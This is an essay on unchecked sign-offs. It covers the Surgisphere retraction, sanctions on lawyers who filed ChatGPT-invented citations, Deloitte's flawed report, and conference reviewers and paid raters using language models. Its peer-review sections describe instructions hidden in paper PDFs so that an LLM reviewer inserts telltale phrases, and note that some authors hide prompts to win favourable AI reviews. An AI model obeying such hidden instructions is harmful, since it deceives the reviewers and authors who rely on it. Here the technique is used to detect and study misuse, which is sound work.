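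The study was retracted within weeks. Scientists, ethicists and doctors had sent the journal an open letter about serious anomalies in the data. *Thank you, James Watson. Thank you, Peter Ellis* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, credits Watson and Ellis with a leading part in the retraction. According to The Hospitalist, The Guardian also found that hospitals that had supposedly supplied data had never heard of Surgisphere.

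Desai's three co-authors, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, then arranged an independent review with his consent. TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset* reports that Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, its client contracts or its full audit report, saying this would break confidentiality agreements. The reviewers withdrew, and the three co-authors retracted the paper because they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study* says a second paper also used Surgisphere data, and its authors asked The New England Journal of Medicine the same day to retract it. Mehra told the journal that not all of them had been given access to the raw data.

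Mario Malički, who studies research integrity at Stanford, objected to the words "no longer", which imply that the co-authors had once been able to vouch for the data. He thought they had most likely taken it entirely on trust.

The co-authors may well have read the manuscript closely, but they had not inspected the evidence behind it, and they could not tell from the tables whether any hospital had supplied the records. Researchers normally trust a colleague's data, much as a bank manager trusts competent staff. But readers take four names on a paper as assurance from four people, and here all of that assurance depended on one man's company. The co-authors also missed some warning signs in the manuscript, since outsiders without the dataset found enough in the published work to challenge it.

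The trial resumed after a safety board found no cause for concern. Its organisers later dropped hydroxychloroquine because early results suggested that it did not help patients. That result doesn't vindicate the Lancet paper, which had used records nobody could check to claim that the drug was dangerous.

### The Lancet's new rules and a false statement that authors still sign

The Lancet responded by requiring papers to name more than one author who has directly accessed and verified the data. If academics work with a company, at least one of those authors must come from the academic team. FDAnews' *The Lancet Bolsters Standards for Research Based on Real-World Data* adds that all authors must sign to confirm they had full access to the data. The journal also promised to find at least one peer reviewer who knows the type of dataset well, which helps only if that reviewer doesn't let a language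 model write the review.

If this rule had applied to the Surgisphere paper, one of the three academics would have had to ask for the data before publication. Either Surgisphere would have refused then, as it did later, or somebody would have had to sign a false statement. The rule is therefore better than a general promise to be accountable. But an author who receives a spreadsheet can check the calculations and still not know whether the patients exist. The Guardian settled that question by asking the hospitals. Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist, told The Hospitalist that no journal can audit such private databases, so "ultimately, it boils down to trust".

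ICMJE (2026) added a section on data access to its recommendations in January 2026. Under ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, all authors should be able to review the data, and in collaborations with companies at least one academic author should actually have accessed it. Malički had wanted every author to take personal responsibility for the data, which would be stricter but may be unrealistic for a paper with dozens of authors from different specialities.

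Authors will also sign such statements when they are untrue. JAMA's journals require at least one author of every paper with original data to declare "full access to all the data in the study". *Is "Full Access to All the Data" Necessary?* (2026) argues that this declaration is false in up to 100 of their articles. The studies used TriNetX, a platform where researchers select groups of patients and run a limited range of analyses through a dashboard. Some authors may have believed that using the dashboard counted as full access. Either way, the wording was a condition of publication, so its presence is weak evidence of what the authors had looked at.

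A more specific contribution statement is harder to sign out of habit. *COVID-19 public health and social measures (PHSM) and early childhood developmental concerns*, a study of Scottish children, lists two of its twelve authors as having accessed and verified the raw data, so a reader who doubts the figures knows whom to ask. The other ten could have seen the data if they had wanted to and had completed the required training.

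## Lawyers and consultants who filed AI text unchecked

Readers of a medical paper usually can't see the data that its authors vouch for. A legal brief is easier to check, because most of the decisions it cites are public. Lawyers give the name, court and page of each case they rely on so the judge and the other side can look it up. If a chatbot invented the case, anyone who looks for it won't find it.

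### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a document in a US federal civil case certifies that they believe its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing that law. They must have reached that belief through "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2026), Judge Julie Robinson cites a Supreme Court ruling that a signature certifies that the signer has read the document. Lawyers are judged by what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so good faith is no defence. They cannot delegate the duty to a colleague. They may sign a brief that someone else wrote, and they need not claim personal knowledge of the facts, which the foreclosure signers did claim.

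An invented case can reveal whether anyone checked a brief's citations, much as a deliberately planted error would. Anyone who looks the case up will almost certainly notice the problem, so d, the chance that an inspecting reviewer catches the defect, is close to 1. An invented case in a filed brief is therefore strong evidence that none of the signers looked it up. Someone may still have read the brief, because a made-up case can look normal on the page.

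A false quotation from a real case is weaker evidence than an invented case that a lawyer filed AI text unchecked. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025) quotes lawyers in New York who had confirmed in a legal database that their cases were real and relevant, but had not compared the quotations with the originals. A real case that doesn't support the lawyer's argument is even weaker evidence, since the lawyer may have read the case and misunderstood it.

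Looking up a case helps only if the source is reliable. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the other side and the court questioned citations that ChatGPT had invented. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, the lawyers who had filed the citations responded with copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

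### Five signers in Kansas

Lexos had sued the retailer Overstock over patents on changing the appearance of a cursor. In June 2025 Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had used an incomplete definition of "cursor image". Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with more than thirty years' experience, drafted most of Lexos's response.

Seth used ChatGPT to find supporting cases for his first draft. For the second, he asked it to act as a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's request, with case law. He put the results into the brief without checking them or telling his co-counsel that he had used AI. The team filed the brief on 7 July, along with another brief that repeated some of the errors.

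Overstock's lawyers noticed the false and misleading citations and attached a table of them to their reply. Robinson later listed eleven problems, including a case called *Hockett v. City of Topeka* that does not exist. The case number given for it belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson had presided over. Eight days after Overstock's reply, Lexos asked to correct the brief, but Robinson learned of the errors only when she reached that request months later. She then ordered all five signers to explain themselves.

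| Signer | What he did before filing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Seth, main author | Used ChatGPT without checking its output | $5,000 fine, and loss of permission to appear in that court |
| Lead lawyer | Read neither brief | $3,000 fine |
| Senior colleague | Read neither brief | $3,000 fine |
| Local counsel | Read both briefs but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine |
| Junior associate | Drafted other sections and made minor edits to Seth's | No fine |

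Robinson publicly admonished all five. Only the lead lawyer and his senior colleague had clearly approved the briefs without reading them. The local counsel was a Kansas lawyer whose signature the court required because the others came from out of state. He received the briefs on the day they were due and read them in full. He had spotted and fixed an incomplete citation in an earlier filing, but the citations in these briefs looked normal.

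The fines depended on more than what each lawyer had read. The local counsel admitted that he should have checked. The two who hadn't read the briefs did not accept responsibility and pointed out that their firm banned AI, but the ban didn't apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere. The associate avoided a fine because nobody had asked or expected him to check a senior lawyer's research.

Seth, whose mother and aunt were dying at the time, said he had meant to check the citations and may have thought he already had. A federal prosecutor in North Carolina gave a similar explanation in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (2026), he lost a draft, had AI rewrite it, and filed the result thinking he had reviewed it. A tired person can easily lose track of which draft they have read, though such explanations are also convenient,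 and the judge criticised the prosecutor's lack of candour.

### When local counsel gets the brief late

Judges differ on how much to blame local counsel. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers at fault for a brief with citations that AI had invented. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

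The Kansas lawyer also received his briefs late and accepted responsibility, yet he paid $1,000. A late draft makes it less likely that local counsel could have checked every citation, but it is also a good reason to ask for more time or refuse to sign.

A judge in Mississippi was much harsher. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi), lawyers on both sides of a dispute over legal fees cited invented cases in their filings. Judge Sharion Aycock discovered this herself when she couldn't find the cases. Both local counsel admitted that they had not reviewed filings that carried their electronic signatures. Legal Tech Monitor's *A Pox on Everyone's House* (2026) reports that Aycock sanctioned all four lawyers and disqualified them from the case.

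### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, started a database in April 2025 of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed.

| Date | Decisions listed worldwide |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 |
| Late December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
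| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The December figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the latest figure comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

Most entries involve people who represent themselves. In the October version of the database, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found that 885 of the 1,492 American entries (59%) involved only such people, while 587 (39%) involved lawyers. In Britain, 64% of the first 100 entries in Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* involved only people who represented themselves and 18% involved lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

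People without lawyers also certify their filings under Rule 11, but many can't afford a lawyer, and they may not know that a chatbot can invent a case or where to check whether a case exists. An invented citation from a lawyer is therefore better evidence that the filer neglected a duty they understood. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026.

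The number of new cases may be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

Part of this fall will probably disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of its entries were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. The fourth quarter was also only about 60% complete. At the same pace it would end with about 200 cases, so there would have to be a great many late additions to cancel the whole fall. Decisions also come well after the filings they concern. In the Lexos case, Robinson ruled seven months after the lawyers filed.

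### Why the count gives no rate

The number of entries depends on four things, only one of which is whether lawyers check their work:

entries ≈ N × u × h × k

Here N is the number of filings prepared with AI, u is the share that people file without checking the citations, and h is the chance that an unchecked filing contains invented material. The last term, k, is the chance that somebody notices, a court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. The database gives only the product of the four.

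Suppose twice as many people use AI, the chance of detection doubles, and better models invent material a quarter as often. The number of entries will then stay the same, even if people check their citations as often as before.

All three changes have probably been under way. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a survey which found that 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection is also easier. Hicks's organisation, the non-profit Free Law Project, offers software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its records. If Charlotin is right about the models, h has fallen too.

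The recent fall in cases is therefore poor evidence that lawyers are reading more of what they file, because unread briefs may now contain fewer obvious mistakes. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". That is a reasonable judgement about invented citations, but a brief whose citations are all real may still have gone unread.

### Which lawyers get caught

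In October 2025, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from the database in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* Half of the 129 law firms and other offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

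Lawyers in small firms have fewer colleagues to check their work and may lack access to expensive databases. The lawyers in *Mata* said their research subscription didn't give them the federal cases they needed. But small firms handle a large share of ordinary litigation. To show that small firms make this mistake more often, Pfefferkorn would need to know how many filings each kind of firm makes with AI. Large firms may also catch more invented cases before filing, even if the lawyer who signs hasn't read the brief, though two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers each appear in her sample.

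### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In a lawsuit, each side has a strong reason to look for mistakes in the other's filings. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Leiske v. Kidd*, the other side exposed invented citations and quotations five days after the filing. Usually nobody has the same reason to check a consultant's report, so an invented source may go unnoticed until a reader happens to recognise it.

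In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by Deloitte's Australian firm that had cost about A$440,000. It reviewed the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by a law professor at his university. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. The book did not exist, and the report also cited other invented works and contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

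Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, with 127 references instead of 141. In it, the firm disclosed for the first time that it had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for part of the work. Deloitte agreed to repay only the final instalment of its fee. The department said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations, but Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations based on such a flawed method.

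The invented book is good evidence that nobody at Deloitte looked up that reference, and the department evidently didn't catch it before publishing the report. Officials and consultants could still have read the report carefully, just as the local counsel in Kansas read the briefs. Rudge found the error because he knew the professor's work, so similar errors in less familiar subjects may well go unnoticed.

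### Whether fines have helped

After the first publicised case in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison hoped the story would teach many lawyers not to make the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), he called that assumption naive. Publicity is a weak warning because many lawyers will never see the story. Experiments on warning messages test more directly whether warnings work.

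Fines have been fairly small. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.38 among American cases involving lawyers where the database records a penalty or fee award. In 2025 a federal judge in Alabama wrote in *Johnson v. Dunn* that reprimands and modest fines were proving "insufficient deterrents".

Some lawyers repeat the mistake. One lawyer in the Mississippi case filed more invented authorities in a bankruptcy court two months after Aycock's hearing. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case, including one with four cases in 30 days. But five is few in a sample of 114 cases. Fines may have deterred many of the others, or those lawyers may have kept filing unchecked work without getting caught.

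The fall in cases during 2026 is some evidence for deterrence, since lawyers had by then seen many colleagues punished. But better models would have produced a similar fall, and nothing in the database separates the two explanations. Judges tend to be more lenient with lawyers who admit their errors promptly, which gives lawyers a good reason to confess after getting caught but less reason to check beforehand.

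### Whether certificates have helped

In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr of Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a human had checked the AI's text. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* quotes his order. By November 2025 hundreds of judges had issued rules or guidance on AI, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025).

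One objection to making lawyers certify their use of AI is that Rule 11 already covers unchecked filings. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* quotes a court that treats an ordinary signature as a promise that the filer has read every case cited. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring a certificate and decided against it.

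Lawyers also sign untrue certificates. The federal court for western North Carolina requires a lawyer, or a paralegal working for one, to check every statement and citation. Reason's *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI-Hallucination Errors Doesn't Entirely Satisfy Judge* describes two lawyers who certified that this had been done and then had to admit filing invented cases and quotations. One had pasted paragraphs from outside experts without checking their sources. The other wrote, "I checked the cases but not the quotes." The judge replied that checking a case includes confirming that it contains the quotation or supports the argument.

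A certificate could still help by reminding lawyers to check, and lawyers who did check would never appear in the database. Comparing similar courts with and without certificates would test this better than collecting failures. But a lawyer who must sign the wording to file a brief may stop paying attention to it, as with JAMA's declaration of full access to data.

### What citation software misses

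Software is probably the most effective of the three remedies against invented cases, because it can find them all in one pass. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests in which even legal research systems gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tests appeared in 2025, and newer systems are probably better.

*Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) describes a Connecticut lawyer who wrote a brief himself and then used AI to improve it. He used LexisNexis, a legal research service, to confirm that every case existed, which is more checking than many of the lawyers in the database did. But he did not properly check the quotations or page numbers, and he missed false quotations. The judge fined him $3,500 because Rule 11 requires lawyers to read the cases they cite.

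Software also means that a brief without invented cases no longer suggests that anyone read it. In the planted-error model, f is the chance of rejecting a defective item without inspecting it. For invented cases, f used to be close to zero, but a lawyer can now remove nearly all of them by running a citation checker on an unread brief.

Fixing an error after someone points it out can be just as superficial. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing cited real cases but included quotations that did not exist. When he learned this, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

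The remaining errors may be harder to find. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. A citation checker won't flag these errors, because the cases in the brief may all be real. To catch them, a lawyer has to read the brief and know what the client wanted to argue.

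## Conference reviewers who let a language model write the review

Unlike lawyers, who sign briefs for paying clients, researchers who review papers for a machine learning conference are usually unpaid, and many do it only because they have to. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which send each full paper to several researchers in the same field, who assess it and recommend whether to accept it. An area chair, usually someone more senior, oversees the reviews for a batch of papers.

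*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023. With some exemptions, each paper's authors had to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, and anyone with four or more papers had to review too. Each reviewer could expect five or six papers. The area chair who wrote *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (2026) had 16 papers to oversee and found it hard to fit them around a job.

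Authors who review under this system have a strong reason to submit something on time. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allowed the organisers to reject all of a reviewer's own papers for missed deadlines or low-quality reviews, but a careless review is much harder to spot than a missing one.

ICML expected reviewers to read the whole body of each paper, though not the appendices, and held them responsible for everything in their reviews. A reviewer who uses a language model may read neither the paper nor what the model wrote about it.

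### Two random phrases for each paper

ICML had two rules on language models in 2026 because its reviewers disagreed about whether to allow their use in reviews. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey answered by 74 past reviewers. About 40% strongly preferred a complete ban, and about 30% strongly preferred a rule that allowed some use.

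The organisers assigned each reviewer one of two rules. The stricter rule banned language models at every stage, apart from incidental use in tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The looser one let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or write the review. On the review form, reviewers confirmed that they had "strictly followed" their rule.

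The organisers also hid an instruction in each paper's PDF, where a language model would read it but a person normally would not. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review, which the organisers had drawn at random for that paper from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that 795 reviews by 506 people under the ban contained both phrases. According to the organisers, all of these people had either chosen the ban or said they would accept either rule but, as with the lawyers' AI certificates, a signed promise did not stop everyone.

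The organisers deleted the 795 reviews. They removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because the test had flagged more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their nominated reviewers were among those caught. These papers had 398 nominated reviewers between them, since some reviewers were nominated for more than one paper. Any co-authors lost their paper too, even if they had followed the rules.

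### Why a false flag was so unlikely

The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at one in 10,000. The chance is so low because they chose the phrases at random, without regard to how anyone writes.

Suppose a person writes a review without a model, and it happens to contain m of the N phrases on the list. The chance that the two phrases drawn for that paper are both among those m is about (m/N)². Adding this up over all R reviews gives an upper limit on the chance of any false flag:

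chance of any false flag ≤ R × (m/N)²

The ban covered about 53,000 reviews. If each contained seven of the 170,000 phrases, the limit would be 53,000 × (7/170,000)² ≈ 0.00009. Seven is only an example, but it shows how the organisers could reach a figure like theirs. The calculation also shows why they used two phrases, since under the same assumption a single phrase gives 53,000 × 7/170,000, or about two false flags.

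*Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) develops the method and explains its advantage over looking for an AI-like style. Some people naturally write like a language model, and a test of style would accuse them repeatedly, but their style has no effect on which phrases the organisers draw. The organisers also checked every flagged review by hand, in case a reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and was only mentioning it.

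The 0.0001 figure applies to reviewers who used no model at all. Agarwal and colleagues say only that the reviewers who were caught used a model at some point while composing the review, so some may have done part of the work themselves.

### Why 1% is a minimum

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews and 1.5% of the 53,000 written under the ban. Reviewers who were allowed to use a model wrote the other 34,000 or so. The ban covered about 63% of reviewers, or roughly 11,000 people, and the test caught between 4% and 5% of them.

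These figures are minimums, partly because models do not always follow the hidden instruction. In the organisers' trials, most models followed it more than 80% of the time. If the test caught 80% of such reviews, the true share would be about 1.9% instead of 1.5%.

That correction is small compared with the model use that the test was unlikely to find. The organisers expected it to catch only some of the most careless cases. It flagged just 2.9% of reviews under the looser rule, but in an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 91.5% of reviewers under that rule said they had used a model. Much of that use, such as polishing text, was permitted.

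In the same survey, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) admitted using a model. The survey excluded reviewers who had been caught, and respondents were more likely than average to have won an award for their reviews, so the true figure may be higher. Respondents who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload or said they were unsure of the limits.

Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, commercial software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. For papers under the ban, it classed only 52% of reviews as human-written. The other 48% include reviews that were only partly AI-written. Some of the reviewers who wrote these may have followed the rules, since the ban allowed grammar checkers, some of which now rely on language models.

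Many more reviewers may have used a model habitually than the 51 people flagged in more than half of their reviews. Reviewers under the ban wrote about five reviews each. Suppose someone used a model for all five, and the test had a 30% chance of catching each one. Of such people caught at least once, four in five would be flagged for only one or two reviews. The other 455 people flagged could therefore include many who used a model every time, as well as people who did it once when they were short of time.

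### What the ban changed

The ban reduced AI use. 1,920 reviewers said they would accept either rule, and ICML randomly assigned each of them one. Pangram classed 48% of the sampled reviews from those under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% from those under the looser rule. Because the assignment was random, the ban is the best explanation for the 13-percentage-point difference. The comparison can't separate the effect of agreeing to the ban from the effect of fearing the penalty.

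The rule made almost no difference to whether papers were accepted, though reviews were slightly longer under the looser rule. In a separate comparison that randomised papers instead of reviewers, ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% of those left under the looser rule. Conference organisers therefore can't tell from acceptance rates or average scores how many of their reviewers are using a model. This doesn't show that AI-written reviews are as good as human ones, because ICML was comparing two rules and many reviewers broke each of them.

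### The estimate that AI wrote 21% of ICLR reviews

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports a much higher figure for another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A detector made by Emi's company classed 15,899 reviews for the 2026 conference as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. If 15,899 is 21%, there were about 76,000 reviews in total.

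To check for false alarms, Pangram ran its detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated. This is good evidence that the 21% includes few reviews that people wrote without AI help, though Pangram sells the detector.

The check can't show how the detector treats reviews that a person wrote and a model polished, because the 2022 reviews probably included hardly any. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which Kim and colleagues cite, tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that they often classed polished human reviews as AI-written. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 detection methods in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* and also found it difficult to identify AI text in individual reviews. Pangram's newer detector is meant to separate edited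 from generated text and may do better, but some of the 15,899 reviews could still contain a person's own judgement in a model's words.

| Conference and rule | Method | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, ban | Hidden phrases | Reviews containing both phrases | 1.5% |
| ICML, looser rule | Hidden phrases | Reviews containing both phrases | 2.9% |
| ICML, ban | Anonymous survey | Reviewers who admitted any use | 22.5% |
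| ICML, ban | Pangram | Reviews not classed as human-written | 48% |
| ICLR | Pangram | Reviews classed as fully AI-generated | 21% |
| ICLR | Pangram | Reviews with any AI involvement | Over 50% |

Different rules explain part of the gap between ICML's 1.5% and ICLR's 21%. ICLR let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it, although submitting a review written entirely by one could break its code of ethics. But most of the gap probably comes from the detection methods, because Pangram's figure for ICML is also far above 1.5%, even under the ban. The hidden phrases gave ICML evidence strong enough to punish individuals, but missed most AI use. A detector estimates the total better, but its false alarms accumulate, as they do when markers look for bought essays. A 1% error rate across 53,000 innocent reviews would mean 530 false accusations. ICLR used detection tools only as a first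 filter and passed suspicious reviews to area chairs.

Emi also found that reviewers gave higher scores in reviews with more AI involvement. He concludes that they were handing over their judgement as well as their writing, since using AI only to polish the prose should not change a score. That is plausible, but lenient reviewers may also put less work into their reviews and so rely more on AI.

The ICML experiment doesn't rule out that AI involvement raises scores, even though reviewers under the two rules gave the same papers almost identical scores. The ban changed only about 13% of reviews. If AI involvement raised a score by 0.3 points on ICML's six-point scale, the average scores under the two rules would differ by only 0.04, which is within the experiment's margin of error of about 0.07.

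### Whether the reviewers read the papers

These figures don't measure whether a reviewer read the paper. One reviewer may study it for a day, decide what is wrong with it and have a model write that up, as an academic might use a ghostwriter. Another may skim the abstract and write every word of the review unaided. Both tests would be more likely to flag the first reviewer, although only the second signed a review without reading the paper.

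Kim and colleagues asked reviewers who used a model how carefully they had read and checked its output, and 84% said very or extremely carefully. The researchers did not ask whether these reviewers had read the paper under review. Three-quarters said a model had saved them time, which could mean less time spent writing, reading or both. Two-thirds had used one to help them understand the paper, which could have supported their own reading or replaced it.

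Mistakes in the reviews themselves can be more revealing. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a blog post, describes an ICLR review that apparently mistook a paper's graphics for white space, probably because the model could not process them. Someone who had looked at those pages would be very unlikely to make that mistake. Another reviewer pasted in the model's introductory remarks along with the review. This suggests, like the "Claude responded" in Luna's summary, that nobody read the text before submitting it, though the reviewer may still have read the paper.

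Missing a serious flaw is much weaker evidence that a reviewer skipped the paper. In an experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted, and the other 78 reviewers are unlikely to have all skipped the paper.

### The dispute over hidden prompts at NeurIPS

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. NeurIPS forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with language models it has not approved, because the papers are confidential. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that several reviewers objected publicly when they found the instructions.

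One of them, the computer scientist Sören Auer, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden text. His suspicion was reasonable, since some researchers do hide instructions to win favourable AI reviews. He changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper and seeing other reviewers discuss it online. The organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who gave a lower score without contacting them would not have received that message.

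Auer objects more broadly that a trap "that presumes bad faith" damages the trust reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, argued that reviewers get too much blame because they are the visible part of a system with bigger problems. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML test, replied that researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" for it because they were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI text without any effort.

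Shah is describing how his own project was received, and nobody seems to have measured whether the tests made researchers less willing to review. But authors also have to trust reviewers, and at ICML more than 500 reviewers had broken a rule they agreed to. The harm to innocent authors is a stronger objection than the insult to reviewers. NeurIPS could have reduced that harm by warning all reviewers that the organisers might add hidden text. Fewer people would probably get caught after a warning, but a test can only deter people who know about it. ICML had announced months in advance that it planned to use automated tools to detect AI use.

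It is also unclear whether NeurIPS controlled false flags as tightly as ICML did. One of its telltale phrases was "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. Atito also found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If every paper had the same phrases, the guarantee from Rao and colleagues would not apply, because it depends on drawing the phrases at random. The organisers declined to discuss the details, saying this would make the method less effective. By early December 2026 they had not published a count of flagged reviews.

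NeurIPS was also running a randomised trial of AI-assisted reviewing but had not yet published results. For each paper, NeurIPS assigned a participating reviewer to work without AI, with a language model and little guidance, or with a model and more structured guidance. Area chairs then assessed the reviews without knowing which condition applied. Because the same reviewer could work under different conditions, the researchers could compare a reviewer's assisted and unassisted reviews.

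The trial logs every prompt reviewers send to the conference's model and every response. These logs should show whether reviewers ask about a difficult proof or just request a list of weaknesses, and they are better evidence than a survey two months later. They won't show whether reviewers read the PDF. Both reviewers and authors have to consent to take part, and reviewers who know researchers will study their conversations with the model are probably more careful than those who secretly paste in a generated review.

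## Paid raters who pass the work to a language model

Some ICML reviewers let a language model judge other researchers' papers for them. The people AI companies pay to judge their models' answers can do the same. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how OpenAI's contractors read a real user's conversation with ChatGPT, summarise what they think the user wanted, and then rate and critique several possible answers.

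### How a click trains a model

In the simplest version of the job, a rater sees two answers and clicks on the better one. The company uses many such clicks to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score and learns to predict which of two answers people will choose. In the most common design, the prediction depends only on the gap between the scores:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of A − score of B

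The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 75% when they differ by 1.1. The company then trains its chatbot to write answers that score highly. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. Companies also test a new model by counting how often raters prefer its answers to the old model's.

Raters sign off on a choice each time they click. A rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and clicks on the one it picks has approved work without reading it, unlike a rater who reads both and uses the chatbot only to write up the reasons.

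### What crowd workers did in 2023

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate of language model use on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where clients pay people for small online tasks. In June 2023 the researchers paid workers there $1 each to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the 46 summaries.

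Ready-made detectors did badly on these texts. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own detector on new ChatGPT summaries and on summaries that people had written for a study before ChatGPT existed. It was right 99% of the time in tests. It flagged 21 of the workers' summaries as more likely than not to be AI-written, 15 of them with at least 98% confidence. With so few summaries, the true share of AI-written ones could be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

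The researchers also recorded the workers' keystrokes, which the detector did not use. Workers typed five of the summaries entirely by hand, and the detector flagged none of them at the stricter setting. It flagged ten of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract.

This is good evidence that many workers used a model for this task, but a poor guide to how often raters use one. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so workers have more reason to use a model for it than for choosing between two short answers, which takes one click.

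### Asking workers not to, and making it harder

The follow-up used Prolific, a similar platform aimed at researchers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups with the same summarising task. Some groups got a request about how to do the work, some faced an obstacle to copying, and some had both. The estimated share of workers who used a model was:

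| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| To use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Not to use a language model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking workers to use their own words had no clear effect. A direct request combined with either obstacle cut estimated model use by more than 40%, but about one worker in six still used a model. Each group had only about 80 people, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

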